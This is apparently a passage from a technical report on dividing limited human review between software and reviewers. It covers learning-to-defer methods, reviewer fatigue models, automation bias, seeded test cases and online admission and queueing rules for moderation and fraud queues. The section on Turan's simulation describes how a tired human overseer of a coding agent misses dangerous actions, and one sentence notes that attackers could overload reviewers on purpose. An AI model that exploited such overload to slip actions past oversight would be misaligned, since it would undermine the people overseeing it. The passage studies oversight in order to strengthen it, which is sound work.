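Alves and colleagues used a public dataset of one million synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones. Fraudulent applications made up 1.1% of the dataset. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and nine simulated analysts and the classifier divided the alerts, each taking about a tenth. The analysts' chances of error depended on the application's details and the alert model's score.

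The six scenarios combined two alert rates with three cost ratios. The main competing method, One-vs-All, trains a separate accuracy model for each analyst and tries the next-best analyst when the best one is at capacity. The table gives costs per 100 alerts, with a missed fraud costing 1. These costs can be compared only within a row.

| Genuine applications flagged | False alarms as bad as one missed fraud | Random assignment | One-vs-All | DeCCaF | Runs in which DeCCaF beat One-vs-All |
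|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 52% |
| 5% | 17.5 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 | 76% |
| 5% | 3.5 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 | 96% |
| 15% | 88 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 84% |
| 15% | 17.5 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 | 100% |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 | 96% |

Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4%. In the first scenario, though, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment, beating it in only 56% of runs. The costs of the two errors differ most in this scenario and one other, and in both, the estimates of analysts' accuracy ranked decisions slightly worse than chance. DeCCaF still did better at the higher alert rate, but the gain may have come from choosing which alerts to leave to the classifier rather than which analyst should get the rest.

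The tests provide less evidence about scarcity than the method's name suggests, because people decided about nine-tenths of the alerts. The choice was almost always which person should review a case, rather than whether anyone should. Each scenario's 25 runs shared one team of analysts and only five sets of training data, so they are weaker evidence than 25 independent trials. A formula generated the analysts' mistakes from the details of each application, so they may be easier to predict than real people's mistakes.

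### Learning from fewer opinions

An operator that is still collecting opinions can choose whom to ask. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) ask at most one expert per training case. Their algorithm keeps a set of routing rules that are still plausible given the data. For each case, it picks an expert at random, then decides whether to ask for an opinion with a probability that depends on how much the plausible rules disagree about that expert. If the rules all agree, the algorithm doesn't ask, because the opinion wouldn't help narrow them down.

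Asking selectively would bias the data towards disputed cases, so the method weights each opinion by the inverse of its chance of being collected: an opinion with a 1 in 18 chance counts 18 times. DeSalvo and colleagues prove that if some available rule makes no errors, the number of opinions needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so four times as many cases need about twice as many opinions. They also report matching the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the queries. The method assumes the operator already knows the correct answer for every training case. A bank often learns whether a payment was fraudulent, but a platform may never get an equally clear answer about a disputed post.

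Another approach fills in the opinions that experts did not give. According to *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), Nguyen and colleagues do this with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the missing opinions and refitting the model to them. They build limits on each person's workload into the same procedure. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows the set of available experts to change with every case. Each expert has a fee, and training leaves out absent experts.

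### Accuracy that falls with the number of reviews

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) notes that DeCCaF relies on advance estimates of expert error. If reviewers tire, an estimate from the morning is wrong by the afternoon, and each review takes time and also makes later reviews less accurate.

Suppose each review lowers a reviewer's correction rate on every later case in the shift by 0.2 percentage points, and 100 harassment cases are still to come. Each harassment case has an expected loss of 1.2, so one more review now causes 100 × 1.2 × 0.002 = 0.24 units of loss later. Reviewing a spam case prevents only 0.19 units. The reviewer should therefore leave the spam until after the harassment cases, even with time to spare, because a review at the end of the shift doesn't reduce accuracy on any later case.

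Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, build this effect into a system they call FALCON. Their simulated reviewer warms up first, so accuracy rises from a starting level to a peak. After that it declines along an S-shaped curve towards a floor. After *n* reviews, accuracy in the declining phase is

floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + exp(*k*(*n* − *n*₀)))

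where *n*₀ is the midpoint of the decline and *k* its steepness. With a peak of 100%, a floor of 70%, a midpoint of 75 reviews and *k* = 0.1, accuracy is about 98% after 50 reviews, 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

FALCON treats a session as a *constrained Markov decision process*, a sequence of choices in which each choice changes the situation for the next one and the whole sequence is subject to limits. The situation consists of the current case and the number of cases the person has reviewed so far. The system gives each case to the software or to the person, and the count rises by one only if the person gets it. A correct decision earns a reward of 1.

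Zhang and colleagues train the system by reinforcement learning, in which software improves its choices by trial and error. They set an upper and a lower limit on the person's share of the cases, each with its own Lagrange multiplier. When the person gets too many cases during training, one multiplier rises and increases the penalty for further deferrals. The other rises when the person gets too few. The system learns from experience how heavily to weigh human effort, whereas the knapsack calculation found that weight by sorting cases.

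The tests used four collections of images, including everyday objects and slides of colon tissue, in sessions of 100 or 200 images. The score is the average accuracy over all ways of dividing the work, from a person deciding everything to software deciding everything. On the everyday objects, FALCON scored 74.0, compared with 71.0 for the best of four methods that assume constant accuracy. On the other three collections the lead was between 0.9 and 1.5 points. The advantage grew when reviewers tired faster:

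| Fatigue pattern, everyday objects | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays high | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| Normal fatigue | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Rapid fatigue | 72.4 | 67.4 |

In these tests, Zhang and colleagues trained each system on the fatigue pattern it would face. FALCON also led, by 2.4 to 4.6 points, on fatigue patterns it hadn't been specifically trained on. A conventional method given a memory of earlier cases still did worse than FALCON. The memory improved that method's results when the person had few cases but worsened them when the person had many.

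All of these reviewers were simulated, using the same family of curves for which Zhang and colleagues designed the system. Every review adds the same amount of fatigue, however hard the case, and nobody recovers during a session, so the results can't show when to give people a break. The reward also counts every error equally. If errors differ in severity, an operator would need to base the reward on the loss that a decision avoids, and the system might then reserve a reviewer's best hour for rare but severe cases.

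### When more review catches fewer errors

If reviewers tire fast enough, sending them more cases can reduce the total number of errors they catch. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this for an AI agent that writes and runs code. The simulation uses 125 actions the agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting files. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing a person's approval and 31 as ones to block. The 83 actions in the last two groups count as dangerous. A language model gives each action a risk score, and actions above a threshold go to a person.

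The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a capacity *C*. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review, down to a floor of 20%:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × reviews beyond *C*)

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is 60% reliable at the 45th review and 20% reliable from the 65th on. Turan varied the threshold and recorded how many dangerous actions got through, either because the software approved them or because the tired reviewer did.

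| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Danger that passes at that share | Danger that passes if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, sending all 125 actions to the reviewer lets through 57% of the dangerous ones, compared with 42% when only 80 go to review. The software scored most of the additional 45 as low-risk, and reviewing them uses up attention that the reviewer needed for the other 80.

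As Turan says, this shape follows from the assumed curve. If the reviewer always caught 70% of dangerous actions, no matter how many actions they had already reviewed, sending more dangerous actions for review would always raise the number caught, and sending safe ones wouldn't lower it. The simulation therefore shows what would happen if people tired in this way, but it can't show that they do. It also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, so its percentages are optimistic.

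The result also depends on the order of the reviews. If the reviewer with a capacity of 25 saw the 83 dangerous actions first, only about 37% of them would pass, which is lower than the best result in the simulation. The 42 safe actions could follow without harm. Seeing the 31 worst actions first would be better still, because the reviewer would miss about 1% of them and these are the most serious errors. Turan's cost table makes approving one of them ten times as bad as approving an action that only needed a person's consent, although the simulation's percentages count both equally.

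No real system could sort the actions that well. Turan's scoring model had to send nearly all the safe actions to the reviewer to catch every dangerous one. An agent may also have to wait for an answer before continuing, which limits how far the operator can reorder its requests. But even a rough ranking would put some of the dangerous actions earlier in the queue, and part of the loss that Turan attributes to too much review comes from reviewing in the wrong order.

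Fatigue of this kind also gives an attacker a reason to overload reviewers deliberately.

### Evidence from real reviewers

There are fewer measurements of real reviewers than models of them. Zhang and colleagues cite a 1997 mammogram study in which the share of cancers that radiologists recognised fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings, with no warm-up. When they gave their simulated reviewer this curve, FALCON still outperformed the other methods on the colon images. The mammogram study supports the general shape of their curves, but it is one study of one task.

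The radiologists' decline was much gentler than the one Turan assumed. They lost 12 percentage points over 100 readings, while Turan's reviewer loses 80 points over 40 reviews. If the reviewer of the 125 agent actions followed a straight-line version of the radiologists' curve and saw the actions in random order, average reliability would be about 73% over 80 reviews and 70% over 125. Reviewing all 125 actions would then catch more dangerous ones than reviewing 80, provided that at least four of the other 45 were dangerous. On that curve, an operator that sent fewer actions to review to spare its reviewers' attention would usually catch fewer dangerous ones.

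A reviewer might approve a mistake out of fatigue, or out of deference to the software, a tendency known as *automation bias*. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found a natural test of this deference in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of suspected child abuse and neglect to investigate. From August 2016, software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each call. It labelled the highest-risk calls "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close them. A software fault then made some scores wrong, and the researchers could later compare the score each worker saw with the one the software should have shown.

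The workers used the scores but did not always follow them. They investigated 66% of the calls that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Those extra investigations seem to have been justified. When workers investigated calls in that range, the county offered services to the family in more than half of the cases where the score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

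These percentages aren't correction rates, because a call that doesn't deserve the mandatory label may still deserve an investigation. Workers judged that about 45% of all the calls in the study did. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones. Outside the highest range, workers showed no clear tendency to discount scores that were too high, so they may correct scores that are too low much better than scores that are too high.

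De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers did well because they could hear what the caller said and look up the family's records themselves, so they didn't depend on the faulty data. Having learned to make these decisions before the software existed may also have helped, so newer staff might not do as well. The study looked back at past decisions, so it couldn't test these explanations.

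The hotline's workload was light compared with content moderation. After exclusions, the study covered 11,802 calls over three years, or about 11 a day for the whole hotline, whereas Meta's published figures imply more than 130 reviews per moderator per shift. The study therefore shows that people can override software errors when they have time and their own information. It doesn't contradict the studies of fatigue, because it didn't measure how accuracy changed with the number of calls.

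Errors are also rare in many queues, and people tend to miss things they seldom encounter. In the running example, only one extremism decision in 50 is wrong. If rarity lowered the correction rate for these cases from 90% to 60%, a review would prevent an average of 2.4 units of loss (0.40 a minute) instead of 3.6. Extremism cases would still come first, but each reviewer would prevent 12 fewer units of loss an hour while appearing to work as before.

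### Dividing distressing work

The assignment that prevents the most loss can be hard on reviewers. When B reviews every extremism case because B is relatively bad at judging harassment, B spends the whole hour on violent material and A sees none. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) reports that repeated exposure to violence, child abuse and hate speech puts moderators at higher risk of post-traumatic stress, anxiety and depression.

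An operator can limit this exposure by adding a constraint, just as it can limit the harm in a category. Suppose nobody may spend more than half of their time on extremism. Each reviewer then spends 30 minutes of every hour on it and 30 on harassment, and together they prevent 51.8 units of loss an hour instead of 55.6, a drop of about 7%. The drop comes entirely from the difference in skill between the two reviewers, so training B to recognise the slang would make it smaller.

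Dividing the work evenly reduces the total harm to reviewers if a second hour of violent material does more damage than the first, because two people with one hour each then suffer less in total than one person with two. If every hour does the same damage, an even division is fairer but doesn't reduce the total. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* notes that few studies follow moderators over time. Surveys that measure people once, such as the first of two studies in *I've Seen Enough* (2025), which covered 166 moderators at an international contractor, can't easily show how harm grows with exposure.

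*I've Seen Enough* also notes that most moderation work is outsourced outside the United States. The company that sets the rules for dividing the work therefore often does not employ the reviewers, and may never see how those rules harm them. A limit on exposure written into the allocation software would apply wherever the reviewers work, unlike a voluntary policy at one contractor.

Little research on fair division concerns how fairly work is shared among reviewers. Allouah and colleagues (2023) apply fair division to moderation at Meta, but divide reviewers' hours among categories of content. A category can get its fair share of hours even if the same few reviewers work all of them.

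### Measuring accuracy with seeded cases

All of these methods require an estimate of each reviewer's accuracy, and ordinary performance figures can mislead when reviewers handle different mixes of cases. Suppose a skilled analyst judges 80% of hard cases and 98% of easy ones correctly, while a colleague manages 70% and 95%. If nine in ten of the skilled analyst's cases are hard and only one in ten of the colleague's, the skilled analyst is right 81.8% of the time and the colleague 92.5%, so the better analyst looks worse. Alves and colleagues warn that a system like theirs could cause this, and suggest regularly giving every analyst some cases chosen at random.

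But random cases contain few errors. In the running example, the software makes one wrong extremism decision every five hours, so reviewers would need 1,000 hours to encounter 200. An operator can measure reviewers faster with *seeded cases*, which have a known correct answer and are added to the queue without telling the reviewer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends testing people who oversee AI agents this way, by inserting outputs known to be bad and recording how many they catch. The operator can also have people rejudge past cases with plenty of time and compare the results with what reviewers catch at normal speed. The difference is an estimate of how much the workload reduces accuracy.

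To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the correction rate from 90% at the start of a shift to 80% at the end, an operator needs about 200 seeded errors in each period. At six minutes per extremism case, reviewing all 400 takes 2,400 minutes. If each minute would otherwise prevent 0.19 units of loss, the test uses time that could have prevented 456 units, about as much as the platform's reviewers prevent in six hours. That seems worthwhile for a measurement that can guide the allocation for months, but it covers only the team as a whole, and measuring each reviewer separately would multiply the review time needed. A single model for the team, like the one in DeCCaF, could reduce that time by using everyone's results to estimate each reviewer's performance.

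The seeded cases should include correct decisions as well as wrong ones. A reviewer who overturned everything would catch every seeded error, and the operator could detect the problem only by seeing correct decisions overturned too. The cases also have to resemble real ones, because reviewers who recognise a test will take more care over it. Even realistic cases can make reviewers seem more accurate than they normally are. If seeded errors are much more common than real ones, reviewers get used to finding errors and stay more alert than they otherwise would. An operator that seeds the queue permanently keeps some of that extra alertness, but one that stops after a month of testing should expect accuracy to fall below what it measured. A seeded extremism case exposes a reviewer to violent material just as a real one does, so it should count towards any limit on exposure.

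Reid and colleagues recommend using the results to set a maximum load for each reviewer at each level of risk. They also recommend tracking how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they override the software. If the load exceeds the maximum, they suggest that the operator slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. They give no figure for a sustainable load and report no trial of the scheme. An operator would have to find the figure from its own seeded cases by comparing the share of errors reviewers catch after 20, 50 and 100 reviews.

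## Deciding which cases to send for review as they arrive

In the knapsack calculation, the platform could see all of an hour's cases before choosing among them. In practice, it has to decide whether to send each post to a person when the post arrives, without knowing what will come next. Suppose it knows the error probability, severity and correction rate of every kind of case, so that future arrivals are the only unknown.

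The right method depends on whether unused reviewer time can be saved. An operator that has bought 10,000 reviews for the month can save them for later, but it can't go back to a case it has let pass. Reviewers on a shift can't save idle time. Cases can wait for them in a queue, although a wrong automated decision usually keeps doing harm in the meantime.

### Spending a fixed budget

Choosing how to spend a fixed budget on cases as they arrive is called the *online knapsack problem*. In the basic version, as *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Concave Packing and Convex Covering Problems* (2024) defines it, items with known values and weights arrive one at a time, and the decision maker must irrevocably accept or refuse each one.

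Suppose the platform in the running example has 200 minutes and the first 20 cases are misleading claims. If it reviews them all, it has no time left for any extremism cases that follow. If it refuses them all and nothing better arrives, it prevents no loss. A sensible rule is to review some of them and become stricter as the time runs down.

Let *z* be the share of the budget already used, *g* the ratio of the highest to the lowest possible value per minute, and *A* = 1 + ln *g*. While *z* is below 1/*A*, the platform reviews every case. After that, it reviews a case only if its value per minute is at least

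lowest value per minute × e^(*Az* − 1)

This threshold reaches the highest possible value just as the budget runs out. In the running example, values run from 0.072 to 0.60 a minute, so *g* is about 8.3 and *A* about 3.12. Each kind of case then has its own stopping point:

| Kind of case | Value per minute | Platform stops reviewing it after |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 0.072 | 64 minutes |
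| Spam | 0.19 | 126 minutes |
| Harassment | 0.28 | 151 minutes |
| Violent extremism | 0.60 | 200 minutes |

If each case takes only a small part of the budget, this rule prevents at least 1/*A* (32% here) of the loss that the best plan could have prevented with hindsight. This guarantee holds for every sequence of cases, including one that an opponent designs to defeat the rule. *Competitive Algorithms for the Online Multiple Knapsack Problem* (2020) shows that no rule can guarantee a larger share.

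To see where it comes from, suppose the hour ends with the threshold at 0.19. Every case the platform refused was worth less than 0.19 a minute, so in the worst case the best plan would have prevented just under 0.19 × 200 = 38 units. Each case the platform reviewed was worth at least the threshold at that moment, and the formula makes those thresholds add up to 38/*A*, or about 12.2 units.

Because the guarantee depends on the logarithm of *g*, it weakens slowly as the range of severities widens. If the best case is worth 100 times as much per minute as the worst, the guaranteed share is about 18%, and at 10,000 times it is about 10%.

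This protection makes the rule less effective in an ordinary hour. If the usual 200 cases arrive evenly mixed, the rule prevents only about 60 units, compared with 73.4 for the best plan. Misleading claims take up about 41 of the first 64 review minutes, and later the rule turns away harassment cases to reserve time for extremism cases that never arrive.

A forecast can greatly improve the guarantee. *Near-Optimal Consistency-Robustness Trade-Offs for Learning-Augmented Online Knapsack Problems* (2024) considers a correct forecast of the lowest value per minute among the cases reviewed in the best plan, which is 0.19 in the running example. Even with this forecast, the platform doesn't know how many of the cases at exactly that value to review. If all 100 spam cases came first and it reviewed every one, it would have 100 minutes left for 180 minutes of better cases.

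Let ω be the share of the budget needed to review every case at exactly that value. The guaranteed share is then 1/(1 + ω). Spam would take 100 of the 200 minutes, so ω is 0.5 and the guarantee rises from 32% to 67%. A platform could achieve this by reviewing a random two-thirds of its extremism, harassment and spam cases, which would take about 187 minutes on average.

### Correcting the price after every case

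Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni (2020), in *The Best of Many Worlds*, analyse a method that needs no forecast. They had advertising and hotel bookings in mind, but the problem is the same. The operator keeps an estimate of the price of capacity and reviews a case if its value per minute is at least that price. After each case it corrects the estimate:

new price = max(0, old price + step × (minutes just used − target minutes))

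The target is the budget divided by the expected number of cases. The price rises after a review that takes longer than the target and falls when the operator skips a case. This is the simplest version of a general method that Balseiro and colleagues call *dual mirror descent*.

Suppose an analyst can review five of the next ten alerts, every review takes the same amount of time, and a review prevents between $10 and $100 of loss. The target is half a review per alert. With a step of $10, the price rises by $5 after a review and falls by $5 after a skip. The table compares this method, starting at a price of $24, with the rising threshold.

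| Alert | Value | Rising threshold | Decision | Corrected price | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | $10 | Review | $24 | Review |
| 2 | $12 | $10 | Review | $29 | Skip |
| 3 | $20 | $13.80 | Review | $24 | Skip |
| 4 | $45 | $26.70 | Review | $19 | Review |
| 5 | $15 | $51.70 | Skip | $24 | Skip |
| 6 | $60 | $51.70 | Review | $19 | Review |
| 7 | $22 | Budget used up | Skip | $24 | Skip |
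| 8 | $90 | Budget used up | Skip | $19 | Review |
| 9 | $10 | Budget used up | Skip | $24 | Skip |
| 10 | $40 | Budget used up | Skip | $19 | Review |
| Loss prevented | | | $167 | | $265 |

The corrected price selects the five most valuable alerts only because it starts at a good value. If it starts at zero, it selects the same five alerts as the rising threshold and prevents $167 of loss. The result also depends on the order in which alerts arrive. If the same alerts arrive from smallest to largest, the method starting at $24 uses its last review on the $45 alert, misses the two largest and prevents $150 of loss.

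Over a long period the starting price matters less. Balseiro and colleagues measure *regret* against the best plan in hindsight, which knows every case in advance. If the cases are independent draws from one unknown distribution, the regret over *T* cases is at most

*C*₁ + *C*₂ × step × *T* + *C*₃ / step

where the constants don't depend on *T*. A large step makes the price jump around, which costs a little on every case. A small step makes it slow to recover from a bad start. With a step proportional to 1/√*T*, the two costs balance and regret grows like √*T*. If the number of cases and the budget both grow a hundredfold, the bound on regret grows only about tenfold, so the shortfall per case falls to about a tenth. No method can do better in general, because for some distributions even a method that knows the distribution has regret of order √*T*.

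The √*T* result also holds when arrivals follow a repeating seasonal pattern. If an opponent chooses the cases, the method guarantees only a fixed fraction of what the best plan would achieve, and that fraction depends on how scarce the budget is.

The seasonal result is less useful for a staffed review team than for an operator with prepaid reviews. The best plan in hindsight may save review minutes from a quiet night to use at noon, but the unused minutes of people on a night shift can't be saved.

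### A cut-off that moves with the backlog

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* models a system in which a language model can answer queries or defer them to experts, who work through a queue. At most one query arrives per round, and the experts always answer correctly. The operator pays a fee for each query the language model defers, a holding cost for each query in the queue, and an error cost for each wrong answer the language model returns.

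Let *F*(*b*) be the expected future cost with *b* queries in the queue. Returning the answer costs its expected loss, *p* × *s*, plus *F*(*b*), and deferring costs the fee plus *F*(*b* + 1). The operator should therefore defer when

*p* × *s* > fee + *F*(*b* + 1) − *F*(*b*)

The right side is the *marginal cost* of deferral. Without the two *F* terms, this would be Chow's rule with a fixed deferral cost. The paper proves that the marginal cost never falls as the queue grows, so a longer queue never lowers the error probability at which the operator should defer.

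Computing *F* exactly means working backwards from the last round, but the cost of clearing the queue gives a good idea of its shape. Suppose an expert finishes a query with probability μ in each round, so each takes 1/μ rounds on average. While the expert handles the first of *b* queries, *b* are in the queue, then *b* − 1, and so on. These numbers add up to *b*(*b* + 1)/2, so

clearing cost = holding cost × *b*(*b* + 1) / (2μ)

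One more query raises this by holding cost × (*b* + 1)/μ. With a holding cost of 1, a service rate of 0.5, a fee of 5 and an error cost of 100, the cut-offs are:

| Queries in the queue | Marginal cost | Defer if the error probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7% |
| 5 | 17 | 17% |
| 10 | 27 | 27% |
| 20 | 47 | 47% |

A fixed cut-off is wrong at most of these queue lengths. If an answer has a 20% chance of error, a cut-off of 7% defers it even when ten queries are waiting, which incurs a loss of 27 to avoid an expected loss of 20. With a cut-off of 27%, the same answer is returned even when the experts are idle and deferring it would incur a loss of only 7.

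This count is slightly too high for the last round, because a new query incurs no holding cost in the round it arrives. The exact cut-offs for that round are 6% with an empty queue and 26% with ten queries waiting. In earlier rounds the exact cut-offs can be higher, since one more query also delays those that come later. One round before the end, the cut-offs are 7% and 28% if a query with a 50% chance of error is certain to follow.

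The cut-offs would also be higher if the experts were less reliable. If they corrected only 70% of wrong answers and never changed a right answer to a wrong one, deferring would avoid only 0.7 × *p* × *s*, and the simplified cut-offs would rise from 7% and 27% to 10% and about 39%.

The paper also used simulated experts and a language model's answers to medical exam questions to test a rule that ignores the queue. Taking the queue into account brought no benefit when the experts finished every query before the next round, but it was essential for low regret when they were slower. Both rules had to learn the model's error rates at the same time, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the queue's effect.

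The model gives every waiting query the same holding cost, whether it is a spam comment or a threat, which is a weakness when cases differ in severity.

### Queue length as a price

Lykouris and Weng let the cost of waiting depend on the post. Each period of waiting costs the expected loss per period from the automated decision. Their admission rule, BACID (short for "balanced admission control for idiosyncrasy and delay"), sends a post to review when

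weight × loss per period × lifetime ≥ number of posts of the same kind already waiting

A post's lifetime is the number of periods in which people view it, so the left side is the weighted loss that an immediate review would avoid. The weight is 1/√(*K* × longest lifetime), where *K* is the number of kinds of post.

In the earlier example of borderline posts, kinds X and Y had expected losses of 0.25 and 1.8, which we now treat as losses per period. If both kinds have a lifetime of 10,000 periods, the weight is 1/√20,000, or about 0.0071, and the left side is 17.7 for X and 127 for Y. The platform therefore admits a post of kind X only if at most 17 others of that kind are waiting, and a post of kind Y only if at most 127 others of its kind are.

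The number of waiting posts works like the corrected price because it rises when a post is admitted for review, falls when a review is finished and never drops below zero. BACID therefore doesn't need to forecast arrivals or staffing, but the exact rule in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* requires the probabilities of both.

The rule always admits a post if no other post of its kind is waiting, even if a review would achieve little, so with thousands of narrowly defined kinds it could admit far too many posts. Lykouris and Weng address this in a later version, COLBACID, by counting waiting posts in broader groups.

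### What BACID guarantees

Lykouris and Weng compare BACID with a *fluid benchmark*, an idealised plan that treats posts as a continuous flow. In this plan, reviewers see every admitted post immediately, so waiting causes no loss, and the number of admitted posts has to match reviewing capacity only on average over short windows of time. Averaging over the whole period instead would let the plan use reviewers who start work after all the posts have expired.

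For a fixed window length and long lifetimes, BACID's average regret (its extra loss per period over this benchmark) grows at most in proportion to √(*K* × longest lifetime). The proof splits the loss into harm from posts that nobody reviews and harm from posts that wait for review. A larger weight admits more posts, which reduces the first loss and increases the second. BACID sets the weight to balance the bounds on the two losses.

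Suppose one post arrives in every period, reviewers finish a post with probability 0.5 per period, and a post has a lifetime of 10,000 periods and an expected loss of 1 per period. The benchmark reviews half the posts:

| Rule | Loss per period | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid benchmark | 5,000 | 0 |
| Software decides everything | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| People review everything, oldest first | Approaches 10,000 | Approaches 5,000 |
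| BACID | About 5,100 | About 100 |

Sending every post to reviewers eventually prevents almost no more harm than sending none, because the queue grows by one post every two periods and reviewers end up reaching each post only after its views have ended. Under BACID, about 100 posts wait at any time, and a post admitted for review waits about 200 periods, or 2% of its lifetime.

Quadrupling the lifetime would quadruple regret for the rule that leaves everything to software but only double it for BACID. Lykouris and Weng prove that regret can grow in proportion to the lifetime for software alone and for people alone. They also construct a setting in which every deterministic rule that doesn't change over time has an average regret of at least √(longest lifetime)/6. BACID therefore has the best possible dependence on lifetime among such rules, but this result doesn't show the same for its dependence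 on *K*.

A queue of 100 is longer than necessary in this example. A post arrives in every period, so one or two waiting posts would keep the reviewers busy. The longer queue would keep them busy if there were gaps in arrivals, which BACID can't predict.

The regret figures for BACID and the rule in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* are not comparable. That paper measures regret against the best policy facing the same queue, while BACID's regret is measured against the fluid benchmark, which has no waiting. Both analyses assume that reviewers correct every error they see. If reviewers corrected only 70% of errors on posts of kind Y, a sensible version of BACID would stop admitting those posts at about 89 waiting posts instead of 127.

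### Fixed thresholds under a changing load

Lykouris and Weng simulated 500,000 periods with two kinds of post. Posts of the first kind are usually harmless, so reviewing one avoids a loss of only about 0.08 per period. Posts of the second kind are close to borderline, and reviewing one avoids about 0.35. On average, 0.2 posts of the first kind and 0.4 of the second arrive each period. Reviewers can finish 0.45 posts per period for 4,000 periods, then only 0.10 for the next 1,000, and the cycle repeats.

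A fixed threshold between the two kinds would admit every post of the second kind and none of the first. Although that looks right for most of each cycle, because 0.4 is less than 0.45, the backlog grows by about 300 posts while few reviewers are at work, and the full team clears only about 200 of them before the next shortage. After two cycles, about 200 posts are waiting even when the backlog is smallest, and a new post waits more than 400 periods. After 100 cycles, the backlog is about 10,000 posts. The longest lifetime in the simulation was 500 periods, so by then every review comes too late.

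Admitting only the first kind avoids a permanent backlog but leaves nearly half of the reviewing capacity unused and the more valuable posts unreviewed. With BACID's limits for a lifetime of 500, at most six posts of the second kind and two of the first wait at once.

The simulation also included a rule that was given the arrival rates and the number of reviewers in every period. It admitted the share of each kind of case that the fluid benchmark prescribes, without adjusting for the actual queue. Its regret was also much higher than BACID's, probably because it admitted as much work as the reviewers could do on average, so chance variations built up a long queue that it never corrected.

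BACID's regret stayed close to zero at every lifetime from 50 to 500 periods, while the regret of the five other rules generally grew in proportion to the lifetime. The simulation used invented arrivals, known loss distributions and perfect reviewers, so it shows how fixed rules fail but doesn't measure how much a real platform would gain.

A moving threshold can't make up for too few reviewers. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) studies software whose reliability drifts over time. Its policy lowers the threshold for sending cases to people while the software is less reliable, which temporarily lengthens the queue instead of letting more risky decisions through. If arrivals and drift exceed a limit the paper identifies, no policy can maintain the safety standard without the queue growing endlessly. In the running example, the ceiling of 40 units on misleading claims would make the queue grow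 this way, because it needs 78 more minutes of review an hour than the platform has. After eight hours the backlog would hold 624 minutes of work, more than the whole team can do in three hours.

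## Choosing which waiting case to review next

Once admission rules have set how much work waits, the order of review controls how much harm the waiting cases do. If one reviewer has 100 posts to review and each takes three minutes, the last post stays up for five hours. That delay does little harm unless people are still seeing the post.

A case's *holding cost*, *h*, is the loss it causes per minute while it waits. It has the same formula as the value of a review, *p* × *s* × *c*, but with severity measured per minute.

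### Swapping two cases

Suppose a video has a holding cost of 6 units of harm a minute and takes 10 minutes to review, while a comment has a holding cost of 2 and takes 2 minutes. If the reviewer starts with the video, the video does harm for 10 minutes and the comment for 12, for a total of 60 + 24 = 84 units. If the reviewer starts with the comment, the comment does harm for 2 minutes and the video for 12, for a total of 4 + 72 = 76. The comment should go first, although the video does three times as much harm per minute.

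The same comparison works for any two neighbours in a queue. Reviewing case A just before case B makes B wait *t*ᴀ minutes longer, which costs *h*ʙ*t*ᴀ. The opposite order costs *h*ᴀ*t*ʙ. Swapping the two doesn't affect any other case, so A should go first when

*h*ᴀ / *t*ᴀ > *h*ʙ / *t*ʙ

The ratio is 0.6 for the video and 1 for the comment. Any queue that isn't sorted by this ratio has two neighbouring cases in the wrong order, and swapping them reduces the loss, so the sorted order is best. With the service rate μ = 1/*t*, the ratio is *h* × μ. Queueing theorists call sorting by this ratio the *cμ rule*, where *c* is the holding cost. We use *h* here because *c* already stands for the correction rate.

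The swap argument assumes that all cases are already waiting and that their holding costs stay constant. The standard result for a queue with new arrivals also requires constant holding costs, and it assumes exponentially distributed review times. Under that assumption, the time a reviewer has already spent on a case doesn't help predict the time remaining.

### When waiting becomes more costly

Many posts cause harm at an increasing rate as they spread. The *generalised cμ rule*, which Van Mieghem introduced in 1995, accounts for this by using the holding cost at each case's current age, *h*(age). A free reviewer takes the case with the highest μ × *h*(age).

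The rule is optimal only in the limit as the system grows and reviewers approach full utilisation. It also requires a convex delay cost, meaning that a case's holding cost never falls as it waits. Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024), in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, found that the original argument did not prove its most important step. That argument also analysed the total time a case spends in the system, which is unknown until the review ends, whereas the rule uses the case's current age. They proved the result for ages in a single-reviewer queue, under the stronger condition that the holding cost rises at or above some minimum rate. *Optimality of the generalized cμ-rule in the moderate deviation regime* (2015) proves optimality in a different limit and defines a version for reviewers who finish each case before choosing another.

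Outside these limits, the generalised rule moves a case forward too late, only once its holding cost has become high. *LookAhead* (Gurushankar, Li and colleagues, 2026) corrects this for a queue with one reviewer and two kinds of case, one with a rising holding cost and the other with a constant one. For the kind with the rising cost, the rule uses the expected holding cost a random time *X* from now. *X* follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/(μ₁ − λ₁), where μ₁ and λ₁ are the service and arrival rates of that kind.

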